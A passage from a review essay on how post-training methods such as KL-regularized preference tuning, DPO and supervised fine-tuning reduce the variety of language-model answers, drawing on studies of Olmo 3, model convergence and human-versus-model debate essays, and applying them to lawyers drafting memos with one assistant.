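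These accounts fit the same formula. A higher β protects variety, but only the variety the reference model already had. The problem Slocum and colleagues identify is therefore that the penalty is weak and nothing else controls variety separately. Removing the penalty would make that problem worse.

A strong penalty also has a drawback. Xiao and colleagues show that even with a perfect reward model and β = 1, the tuned model matches the raters' preferences only if the reference model gives the answers equal probability. If the reference model gives an answer almost no probability, the tuned model will too, even if many raters prefer it. They call this preference collapse. When they compared pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the reference model often put nearly all the probability on one of the two. They suspect this is partly due to differences in length, because longer texts have much lower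 probabilities. The result is hard to apply to arguments, because many texts can make the same argument and a rare text may express a common one.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, by GX-Chen and colleagues, extends the point to rewards for correct answers. If two correct answers earn the same reward, the objective does not make the rarer one more likely relative to the other. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence between the two models does not solve this. GX-Chen and colleagues report that a modified objective improved both diversity and performance.

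Slocum and colleagues propose a remedy, soft preference learning, that gives the entropy term its own weight, α. The optimum is then proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α). With α = 1, β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, raters who split 60/40 again produce a model that splits 60/40.

They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, generating 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. The usual way to get more varied answers is to raise the temperature, which makes unlikely words more probable. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure. One diversity measure was a language model's rating of logical disagreement between answers, which is closer to variety of argument than semantic distance is.

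Quality still fell when the researchers pushed variety far enough. The best results came at settings short of full proportionality, perhaps partly because much disagreement among raters is noise. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data the researchers used, and a model that reproduced every disagreement would reproduce raters' mistakes too. On easy and medium mathematics problems, standard DPO did best.

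Xiao and colleagues also replaced the KL penalty with an entropy term. Their first version made a small model, OPT-1.3B, produce largely meaningless text. A second version, which applied the entropy term only to text that was reasonably likely under the reference model, reduced the mismatch between the tuned model and the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. These figures measure how closely the tuned model matches the reward model, and a close match would still produce a narrow range of answers if the reward model strongly favoured one argument.

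### Raters who favour familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, place the cause in the preference data. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, the reward contains a bonus for typical text:

r(y) = true quality of y + a × ln π_ref(y)

Here a is the strength of the typicality bias. Substituting this reward into the optimum raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + a/β. Among answers of equal quality, the most common one then makes up a larger share than it did originally.

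To estimate a, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. Raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and the estimate of a was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model the researchers used to measure typicality. With a = 0.57 and β = 0.1, a 60/40 split between two equally good arguments in the reference model would become about 94/6 after tuning. This is only a rough illustration, because the researchers measured probability per token (a word or part of a word) and the formula concerns whole answers. The estimate of a could also be too high, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more typical.

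If raters' considered preferences cause the narrowing, the model should move towards the majority's favourite argument, even if the reference model seldom makes it. If familiarity causes it, the model should move towards the argument the reference model already made most often.

Models now do much of the rating, so a tuned model that favours typical text could reinforce that bias in later models trained on its ratings. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested for this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, using two families of 7-billion-parameter models. Post-training made the models' stories 7% to 25% more predictable per token to a model from the other family. But when judging which story was better, the post-trained models favoured predictable stories about as much as their base models did. The data do not rule out a shift of up to about 5 percentage points on the pairs that differed most. The study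 used only ten story prompts and small models, so it is weak evidence about legal drafting, but it does not support the idea of a growing bias.

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no retraining, called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each. They reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, but when asked for a distribution of jokes it gives a typical distribution, which is varied.

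In creative writing, verbalized sampling raised semantic diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary prompts. After DPO, a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model kept 24% of its base model's diversity on a poem task with ordinary prompts and 67% with verbalized sampling. Human raters also saw more variety, but for jokes, simply asking for a list achieved much of the gain. On a four-point scale, they rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 with ordinary prompts, 2.93 when the user asked for a list and 3.01 when the user also asked for probabilities. For poems, the ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, so asking for probabilities made more difference than it did for jokes.

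These results suggest that tuning hides much of a model's variety without erasing it. Repeating the same question is a poor way to recover that variety. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reviews evidence that models can describe a distribution more accurately than they can draw answers from it, and *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces this gap to post-training. A lawyer would therefore do better to ask once for five readings of the wind clause than to ask for one reading five times. But if all forty lawyers receive the same five readings and choose the most probable one, the firm gains no variety.

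### Several groups of raters and one reward

If raters choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time, every rater may lean slightly towards A, or 60% may always choose A and 40% always choose B. A single reward model trained on the pooled comparisons cannot distinguish these cases. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a model tuned on one reward must fall short for a group with distinctive preferences, and that the guaranteed shortfall is greater when the group is a smaller share of the raters. In their experiment with film reviews, most raters wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. The tuned model wrote very positive reviews and ignored conciseness.

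On this account, narrowing should be worst where raters belong to distinct camps, such as lawyers for insurers and lawyers for policyholders. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) provides some evidence that models do poorly on divided questions. In one set of international opinion data, no answer had more than 60% support in 57% of question-country pairs. When asked directly, models put too much probability on one answer in such cases. This finding fits the other accounts as well as this one.

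Chakraborty and colleagues propose learning a separate reward for each group, then training the model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. This did better than existing methods in their tests with GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model. But the method doesn't necessarily widen the range of answers. The best result for both groups of film reviewers may be a short, positive review every time. Similarly, a model writing forty legal memos might produce the same compromise memo each time.

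### Narrow examples and chat templates

Some narrowing may come from narrow training examples rather than from preferences. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. If so, more varied examples should help.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this with four small assistant models. They measured how often two answers to the same prompt match, which is the reciprocal of the effective number. Before fine-tuning on human survey answers, three of the four models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After fine-tuning on enough human examples, all four came close to the human rate. On programming tasks, some models started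 out less varied than people and others more varied, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level. A firm could try the same with its old memos, although survey answers are much simpler than legal arguments and the model might also learn the memos' errors.

The format of a prompt can also restrict variety. Chat products wrap each request in a template, with hidden markers that separate the user's text from the model's. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) compared full templates with bare instructions on five models and nine tasks, and the bare instructions gave more diverse answers in 41 of the 45 comparisons. Preference tuning cannot explain the whole effect, because one of the five models had supervised fine-tuning but no preference tuning, and its diversity on one story task still rose from 0.39 to 0.56 without the template. A lawyer using a commercial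 assistant can rarely remove the template, and Yun and colleagues found that matching the format used in training matters for following instructions and for mathematics.

More than one of these causes can operate in the same model. Karouzos and colleagues found that one line of Olmo 3 models lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, which fits the explanation from narrow examples better than the one from the KL formula.

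### From a model's probabilities to a lawyer's memo

The formula describes an optimum that real training only approaches. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping training early reduces the imbalance without removing it. The formula also applies to whole answers, and one answer can contain several arguments. If raters prefer memos that set out both readings of the wind clause, tuning will make such memos more common, so more lawyers will see both readings.

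The theory also doesn't cover what a professional keeps from a draft. Suppose the 98/2 model gives thirty-nine lawyers a draft arguing for A and one lawyer a draft arguing for B. If ten of the thirty-nine disagree and rewrite their memos to defend B, the firm has 29 memos for A and 11 for B. Lawyers can also narrow the range themselves. If each asks the 60/40 model for three drafts and keeps one that argues for A whenever there is one, a lawyer keeps a draft for B only when all three argue for it, which happens about 6% of the time. The firm's memos would then divide roughly 94/6, compared with 60/40 for the model's answers.

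## Experiments on models before and after post-training

If the theory is right, a model should give less varied answers after preference tuning than before it. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to summarise Reddit posts. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then RLHF with about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. For each of 500 posts, they generated 16 summaries with the SFT version and 16 with the RLHF version.

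After RLHF, the model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in both wording and semantic distance, while its summaries of different posts were only slightly more alike. A classifier for contradictions and implications showed no meaningful difference between the versions before and after RLHF, but accurate summaries of the same post are unlikely to contradict one another anyway.

Kirk and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty for drifting from the SFT model. In theory this should preserve more of the SFT model's variety, but variety fell further and the summaries got worse. This is a reason not to use the formula to predict variety.

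The study's diversity results did not include the base model, so they could not show how much variety SFT had already removed. In a preliminary check of models trained to follow general instructions, the researchers found no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF, perhaps because their measures suit short texts. Later work included the base model, and its results considerably changed the overall conclusions.

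### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The most detailed comparison of training stages comes from Karouzos and colleagues, who tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They had each version answer every prompt 16 times across 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values.

The versions form three lines that start from the same base model. Models in the Think line write out their reasoning before they answer. In the SFT stage, the developers trained them on about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. Models in the Instruct line answer directly. The developers made them by taking the Think model after SFT and training it on about 2.2 million more examples from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. For the RL-Zero line, the developers applied reinforcement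 learning to the base model with no SFT or preference tuning.

The table shows how much semantic distance each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

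In the Think line, almost all of the loss came before any preference tuning. The Instruct models started from the Think model, which had kept only 38% of the base model's semantic distance. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the broader examples then widened their range, raising the figure to 62%.

These results indicate that training data explains some of the loss of variety attributed to preference tuning. The two lines went through the same methods in the same order, yet they lost variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that SFT teaches a model to reproduce its examples, and that examples from two closely related models cover a narrow range of answers. That leaves little variety for DPO to remove. But preference tuning still matters when a model has some variety left. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 23 of the remaining 62 percentage points, more than a third.

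The two sets of examples differ in their sources, their tasks and whether they include reasoning, and nobody varied the number of source models alone, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one difference. Both lines also ended with nearly the same level of variety, so broader examples may affect when a model loses variety more than how much it finally keeps. Karouzos and colleagues think that raising the final level would take a different training objective.

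The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's semantic distance but improved much less. They solved between 50% and 61% of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the final Think model. A language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. The semantic distance kept also depended on the reward. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99%, and models rewarded for working code kept 88%.

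Sixteen answers from the base model had a Vendi score of about 3.4, meaning they were as varied as about 3.4 completely different answers. Sixteen from the final Think or Instruct models scored about 1.8. For stories, the score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, even though the judge preferred the final models' stories more than 97% of the time. The wording stayed at least as varied, so someone reading a few answers side by side might not notice the loss.

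Turning off the Think models' step-by-step reasoning barely changed the variety of their final answers, although it lowered accuracy by 32 points on one set of geometry problems. Turning off an assistant's reasoning mode therefore probably won't give a lawyer a wider range of interpretations.

### Whether training creates the favourites or reveals them

A base model may already favour certain answers but show this only when it starts to behave like an assistant, as Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*. They first confirmed that SFT matters in larger models, testing Olmo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters and Tülu 3 at 8 and 70 billion. After SFT, answers to most of their 100 open-ended prompts already had an average similarity above 0.7. DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly, and nearly the same prompts had the most uniform answers throughout.

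The researchers then fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B themselves, using about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The fine-tuned model still favoured one comparison for every topic except hope.

Next, the researchers added one metaphor for each test topic to the training examples. When the metaphor used the comparison the model already favoured, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers. When the metaphor compared the topic to food, as in "time is a sandwich", the model did not use it. For time, the model used the food metaphor only after the researchers included it five to seven times.

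A prompt alone could also make base models repeat one answer often. When the prompt only introduced a metaphor about time, the base version of Llama 3.1 gave varied answers. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant's reply might, the model compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. The base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs.

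This fits Padmakumar and He's result for essays written with a base model, which had no cue to behave like an assistant. If the finding extends to arguments, a firm that fine-tunes a model on its old memos may make readings the model already gives occasionally more common, but the model might not learn a reading that appears in only one memo.

The fine-tuning experiments covered only one small model and five metaphors. The favourite comparison sometimes changed between the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1, so post-training does more than uncover a fixed preference. Recent base models have also learned from web text that probably includes the output of earlier assistants, so some of what looks like a base model's own preference may come from the post-training of older models. Fortier and colleagues suspect something similar of Qwen3, which needed less prompting to converge.

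### How much of the lost variety was error

Some of a base model's variety consists of errors, such as wrong sums and programs that crash, and losing those does no harm. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss of variety remained for following instructions, 57% to 64% for mathematics, and under 10% for one set of programming problems. Removing errors therefore explains most of the narrowing on some programming tasks but only a small part of it on following instructions.

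*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* makes the objection more generally, arguing that only variety among acceptable answers has practical value. The study used 108 programming tasks that specified a program's input but left open what the program should compute. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something, and two valid programs counted as different if they gave different outputs on the same test inputs.

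Post-trained models did better than base models on this measure because many more of their programs were valid. Models tuned with reinforcement learning also did better than SFT models, while the gain from DPO over SFT was not statistically significant. But the valid programs from preference-tuned models generally varied less than those from SFT models.

Both findings can hold for the same set of texts. Suppose a base model drafts 40 memos on the wind clause, of which 10 are usable and contain five different arguments in total. A tuned model also drafts 40, of which 38 are usable and contain six different arguments in total. The tuned model produces one more usable argument, even though its usable memos are far more repetitive.

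A law firm, however, would compare memos written with an assistant to memos its lawyers would have written alone, not to a base model's output. Most of the lawyers' own memos were already usable, so the firm gains little from the higher share of valid answers but still gets the repetition. The test for validity was also undemanding, since a program only had to run. The study repeated the comparison with stories and again found an advantage for preference-tuned models, but a language model judged both the quality and the similarity of the stories.

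Users can sometimes improve accuracy by asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer, but this helps less when the model repeats itself. On the grade-school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that a vote among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4, partly because the Think model was already right 93% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because a model's answers tended to agree on the misconception. If a lawyer asks an assistant about a clause five times and gets the same reading each time, the agreement shows that the assistant is consistent but is only weak evidence that the reading is right.

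### Contested questions

On prompts about contested values, the final Think model's answers still contradicted one another more than they agreed, despite the 78% fall in semantic distance. In the Instruct line, the answers came to agree more than they contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues take this as a sign that the Instruct models became more uniform in their positions as well as in how they expressed them. The researchers did not identify which positions disappeared.

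In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) compared ten 7-billion-parameter models with people. The models came in five pairs, and the two models in each pair differed mainly in whether they had been preference-tuned. In one task, they used each model to simulate 150 people and asked each simulated person twice which colour went with each of 199 words. A group scored high if answers varied more between people than between one person's two attempts.

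People scored 15.82, and every model scored much lower. Preference tuning lowered the models' scores by about 0.5 on average. That drop is small compared with the human score, so preference tuning probably explains little of the gap between models and people on this task.

In the other task, the models judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. Murthy and colleagues estimated the probability that a group held more than one concept of the same thing. For people, it was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference tuning lowered the models' probabilities by about 0.08, and only a few models without it matched people. Unlike people, the models did not show more disagreement about politicians than about animals. One pair of Gemma models went against the general pattern in some settings.

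Murthy and colleagues also tried to make the simulated people more varied by giving each a race, gender, home town and occupation. This helped less than adding irrelevant or scrambled sentences from Wikipedia. A firm that tells its assistant to answer as forty different lawyers may therefore get fewer distinct readings than it expects.

Lawyers can also tell an assistant which side to argue. If this always worked, a narrow default would matter less, at least to lawyers who knew which other readings to ask for. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training can also weaken a model's ability to follow such instructions. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side in everyday choices, such as those between individual autonomy and the interests of a group. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models soon chose the trained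 side on nearly every neutral question, even in areas of life the training had not covered.

As training continued, the models also got worse at choosing the other side when prompted to. They seldom refused; more often, they could no longer tell which answer matched the requested side. The ability lasted longer in free text, where some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it. The researchers then trained the models only to identify which view each answer expressed, which restored much of the lost ability and left their default side mostly unchanged.

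This experiment deliberately used one-sided training, and Dierking and colleagues do not present it as a description of commercial assistants. A commercial assistant will probably argue that the wind must strike the house directly if asked to. The experiment is more useful as a guide for firms, which should test both which reading an assistant gives by default and how well it argues for the others on request.

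### Whether another company's model would help

If one assistant narrows a firm's memos, adding a second from another company may not help much, because different models can give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. Their main results cover 25 of the models. In 79% of cases, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and it was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, those two models used some of the same phrases.

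These scores make the models look more alike than they are. Jiang and colleagues compared them with a baseline of answers to different requests, which have a similarity of only about 0.1. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the answers of 43 of the original models and compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Those pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Two companies' models can therefore have a similarity of 0.71 while expressing entirely different ideas. But the models do converge somewhat, since the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

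Another statistic in *Artificial Hivemind* bears more directly on the choice of vendor. For each request, the researchers pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar, which came from about eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the number would be one if every model had its own distinct answers, and about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. By this measure, the models' answers overlap but still differ from one model to another.

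Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for 50 metaphors about time each, and had a language model label the comparisons. Of the 750 answers, 604 compared time to a river. Models from all three companies must have made this comparison, because no two companies had enough models in the test to produce 604 answers. However, answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither study has a human baseline, so it is unclear whether the models' answers were less varied than people's would be on the same tasks.

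Changing the prompt did not clearly add ideas either. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts that asked for originality or told the model to avoid the obvious choice. Semantic measures of variety rose substantially. Under the two strongest prompts, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, and more answers could not be classified.

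*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a task closer to professional work: producing hypotheses in response to scientific papers. Hypotheses from different models were nearly as similar as hypotheses from the same model. Models that wrote longer hypotheses repeated themselves more, but length was only weakly related to how similar a model's hypotheses were to those of other models. A research group that used several models to get independent ideas might therefore gain less than it hoped, although this study, too, measured similarity of text rather than counting distinct hypotheses.

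A second assistant will probably add something, but a firm should measure how much before paying for it. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares 18 recent models on a scale where 1 means that two models' answers differ no more than answers from a single model, and 0 means that they differ as much as randomly paired answers. A firm could make the same comparison with arguments. For example, if twenty memos from one assistant contain three readings of a clause, the firm can check whether ten memos from each of two assistants contain more than three in total.

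### Model size, sampling settings and tasks

Most of the comparisons between training stages used models with about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the assistants that professionals use. Fortier and colleagues found the same pattern after SFT in models with up to 70 billion parameters, so the effect is less likely to be limited to small models. Developers of the strongest commercial models rarely release the versions from before post-training, so outsiders can measure how similar these models' answers are but usually can't tell which stage of training made them similar.

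Sampling settings also affect the size of the reported loss. Karouzos and colleagues generated answers at a temperature of 0.6, although the developers of Olmo 3 recommend 1.0 for the base model. A low temperature makes likely words even more likely, and it shrinks a minority answer proportionally more when that answer is already rare. If one word decides between two readings and a base model splits 60/40 at a temperature of 1.0, it splits about 66/34 at 0.6. For a tuned model that splits 98/2 at 1.0, the minority reading falls to about 0.15%. The lower setting may have exaggerated the difference between the base model and the models tuned from it. It cannot explain the whole pattern, because Fortier and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues still found very similar answers at 1.0.

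Raising the temperature does not reliably restore diversity. Murthy and colleagues tested temperatures up to 2.0 and had to discard some of the results because too many answers were invalid. Changing the prompt increased diversity more.

The choice of tasks is the biggest obstacle to applying these results to a law firm. None of the 15 tasks in the Olmo 3 study asks a model to defend a position on a disputed text. The prompts about contested values come closest, but for those the researchers measured semantic distance and contradiction, not the number of arguments. The tasks on metaphors and colour associations resemble legal argument even less. A model that always compares time to a river might still offer several readings of an insurance clause, since the clause gives it specific words to work with. Or it might offer fewer, because legal writing follows standard forms.

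A researcher could test this at little expense with the released versions of Olmo 3. They could take a few clauses that courts have disagreed about, generate memos with the base model and with the model after each training stage, and have lawyers group the arguments without knowing which version wrote each one. The base model would need a prompt that gets it to write memos, and Fortier and colleagues' results suggest that the prompt's wording could itself narrow the range of arguments.

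## Human and model arguments on the same questions

Kim and colleagues used two archives of public debate to compare models' arguments with those of people who answered the same questions. A firm that wants to know what an assistant leaves out needs this kind of comparison, whereas the experiments on training stages compare models with one another.

Room for Debate, a *New York Times* feature that ended in 2018, published short essays by invited writers on questions such as whether restaurants should keep salt shakers on their tables. The researchers sampled 195 of these debates, which contained 1,039 essays with a median length of 352 words. They added 448 longer replies from 61 forums in *Boston Review*, a magazine of politics and ideas. In each forum, invited writers respond to a lead essay. The researchers left out debates on questions whose answers change within a year or so, because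 the models would be writing long after most of the human writers.

Five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7) then wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions. The researchers used three kinds of prompt. In the plain prompt, they gave only the question and asked for one essay. In the variety prompt, they asked for as many essays as the debate had human writers, differing as widely as possible in position, reasons and structure. In the profile prompt, they described one human writer's main argument, background and tone, and asked for the essay that person would write.

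### Main arguments under the plain prompt

Under the plain prompt, 3.4% of the models' main arguments in the *New York Times* debates were unique, compared with 65.3% of the human writers'. In the *Boston Review* forums, the rates were 18.4% for the models and 78.6% for the human writers, and the human rate was higher in 58 of the 61 forums. These rates include one essay from each model.

One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made much the same argument. Among the other seven, one wrote that standards of hygiene differ between cultures, one blamed advertisers for exploiting social anxiety, one saw religious purification as a search for the sacred, and one wanted stricter enforcement of hand washing.

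In the *New York Times* debates, 77% of the models' arguments matched the main argument of at least one human writer. An editor who read a single model essay would usually find its position reasonable, and would have to read several to notice that they all took the same one.

Many of these shared positions were hedged. On Silicon Valley's growing influence in Washington, all five models named better government services as the benefit and weaker democratic accountability as the drawback. On two-sided questions, 63.4% of the models' essays took a strong position for or against, compared with 76.1% of the human essays. The models also supported the proposition more often than people did (56.1% vs. 49.7%). A language model labeled the strength of each position, and the researcher who checked 20 essays agreed with only 14 of the labels. The 13-point difference in strength is therefore much less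 certain than the difference in unique rates.

### Asking for a range of arguments

The variety prompt made each model's own essays much less repetitive. The share of unique main arguments rose to 45% for GPT, 53% for MiniMax, 58% for Claude, 63% for DeepSeek and 82% for Gemini. The human rate was 62%, counting all the writers in a debate.

Yet each model covered only 50% to 55% of the distinct main arguments that people had made. Gemini had by far the highest unique rate, but its coverage was barely higher than Claude's, which was the lowest. Much of the added variety came from arguments that nobody on the human panel had made. Between 48% and 60% of each model's main arguments matched a human one.

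A panel of five or six people leaves out plenty of sensible positions, so an argument that no panellist made may still be reasonable. For example, three models argued for taking salt shakers off restaurant tables because people eat too much salt, an argument none of the six human writers made. But the models sometimes added the same argument as each other. In the Silicon Valley debate, all five argued that the movement of technology workers into government was needed to fix poor public services, which no human writer had said.

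Pooling the essays of all five models raised coverage to 73.9%, but the pool had about five times as many essays as the people had written. It contained 98.1% of the arguments that several human writers shared, but 67.8% of those that only one writer made. The missing arguments were often specific proposals. For example, one writer but none of the models suggested that overcrowded national parks raise entrance fees to reduce crowding and pay for overdue maintenance. In the *Boston Review* forums, the pool covered 63.1% of the human arguments.

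Kim and colleagues did not test how much of one panel's range a second human panel would cover, but the unique rate allows a rough estimate. If 62% of human arguments match no one else's on the same panel, a new panel of similar size and background would match only about 38% of the first panel's arguments. A single model given the variety prompt matched more than that. The estimate may be too low, because editors choose panellists who differ from one another, and a second panel might reproduce the same spread of positions.

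The models also tended to miss the same arguments. If each of the five had independently found a random half of the human arguments, together they would have found about 97% of them, rather than the actual 73.9%. Some arguments may be hard for anyone to think of. Still, a firm that asks several assistants for a range of readings will probably find that they miss many of the same ones.

The same pattern appears on questions where validity is easier to check. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked ten models for mathematical proofs and for responses such as a story about a well-known chemist. When asked repeatedly to prove that there are infinitely many primes, models often gave only Euclid's proof, though mathematicians know at least 200. Ten ordinary requests for a story about someone in a given profession produced between 1.9 and 4 different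 valid names on average. Every model named more people when asked for several at once or repeatedly asked for alternatives, but still favoured the most famous. Kirsten and colleagues used Wikipedia lists as their reference and did not compare the models with people, most of whom would probably also say Einstein if asked to name a physicist.

### Reasons, and how the essays use them

Two essays can support the same main argument with different sub-arguments. To study this, Kim and colleagues chose 16 *New York Times* debates in which at least three people and all five models made the same main argument, then compared their sub-arguments.

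| Essays compared | Unique sub-arguments |
|---|---|
| Different human writers | 41.0% |
| Five models, plain prompt | 9.1% |
| Five models, variety prompt | 22.9% |
| One model, profiles of different writers | 18.4% |
| Five models, profile of the same writer | 6.8% |

The profile prompt resembles a lawyer's instruction to an assistant about which position to argue and for whom. Even with a different profile for each essay, a model's reasons were less than half as likely to be unique as the human writers' reasons. The profiles also didn't bring the models much closer to the reasons people gave. On average, people and models matched about 44% of each other's sub-arguments with the plain prompt and 43% with profiles.

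These figures come from only 16 debates and 62 human essays, but 16 *Boston Review* forums gave a similar result, with unique rates of 42.2% for people and 16.3% for models under the plain prompt. The human and model essays in those forums did not always share a main argument, so this comparison is looser.

The researchers also had a language model compare human and model reasons without labels showing which were which. People cited a particular case or a concrete measure more often than models did. One person writing about coastal flooding pointed to Hurricane Sandy. On cybersecurity, one person recommended complex passwords and frequent software updates, while a model wrote that breaches create externalities, meaning costs for people outside the company. Abstract reasons match one another more easily than specific ones, so the models' low unique rate may partly reflect their broad phrasing.

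Models were also more likely to use the same reason on both sides of a question. The researchers compared essays that took strong opposing positions in 26 two-sided debates. Under the variety prompt, opposing model essays shared 12.7% of their sub-arguments, compared with 6.5% for opposing human essays. On doping in sport, one model essay argued for legalisation because rich athletes can already hide their drug use, and another argued against it because rich countries would have better drugs. The shared sub-arguments were usually only loosely similar, and both rates fell below 1% when the researchers counted only equivalent ones.

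The evidence on essay structure is weaker. The model that labelled each paragraph's role matched the researchers' agreed labels for only 51% of the paragraphs they checked. In the *New York Times* debates, the models followed a supporting paragraph with a proposal 29.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for people, who were more likely to add another paragraph of support. The variety prompt changed this pattern only slightly. In short essays, the models also overused the sequence of a claim, support and then a proposal, but this sequence was rare among both people and models in *Boston Review*.

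### How fair the comparison is

The editors invited people who would disagree. Forty lawyers at one firm share training and authorities and weren't hired to take different sides, so a human unique rate of 65.3% is probably too high a benchmark for their memos. This objection is weaker for the sub-argument result, which compares people who had already reached the same main argument.

The figure of 3.4% probably exaggerates how alike the models' essays are. For each model, Kim and colleagues grouped the plain-prompt essays by main argument and took the most typical essay from the largest group as its representative. If each of five models made argument A in 40% of its essays and spread the rest over arguments that no other model made, all five representatives would argue for A and their unique rate would be zero. If the researchers had drawn one essay at random from each model, about 65% of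 the arguments would be unique, the same as for people. Real models are unlikely to be that varied, because repeated answers from one model tend to be very similar. But a firm whose lawyers all use one assistant needs to know how often its answers repeat the same argument, and the researchers give that figure for the variety prompt but not for the plain one.

The instructions may also have narrowed the models' essays. The plain prompt told the models to engage directly with the specific issue and rely on evidence and reasoning, while human writers could change the subject. One contributor to the cleanliness debate concluded that control over suburban life is futile and that peace comes from accepting mess. That essay widens the range of human arguments without really answering the question, and a court would have no use for a similar legal argument. Kim and colleagues warn against reading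 the results as evidence that people argue better.

The model that extracted and matched the arguments was also from the same Gemini family as one of the five models compared, so it may make different errors on human essays than on model essays.

The models may also have seen some of the human essays during training. To test whether this explains the result, the researchers looked at six *Boston Review* forums published between May 2025 and February 2026. In those forums, 84.0% of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models' under the plain prompt. The variety prompt recovered 53.8% of the human arguments. All six forums appeared after Gemini's training cutoff. The check is still weak, because only one forum clearly appeared after GPT-5.5's cutoff and one after Claude's, and the other two developers do not disclose theirs. However, memorising the human essays should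 have made their arguments easier to reproduce, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the low coverage.

Kim and colleagues' caution about legal reasoning seems justified. A writer on national parks can propose almost anything, whereas earlier decisions and rules of interpretation limit what anyone can argue about an insurance clause. The range of human arguments would then be smaller, and the gap between humans and models might be too. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a comparison of AI models with human legal judgments, gives a reason to expect some gap in law as well. It attributes models' similar answers to their shared architectures, training objectives and fine-tuning methods, none of which is specific to public debate. The evidence it cites comes from open-ended prompts in general.

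### Whether preference tuning explains the gap

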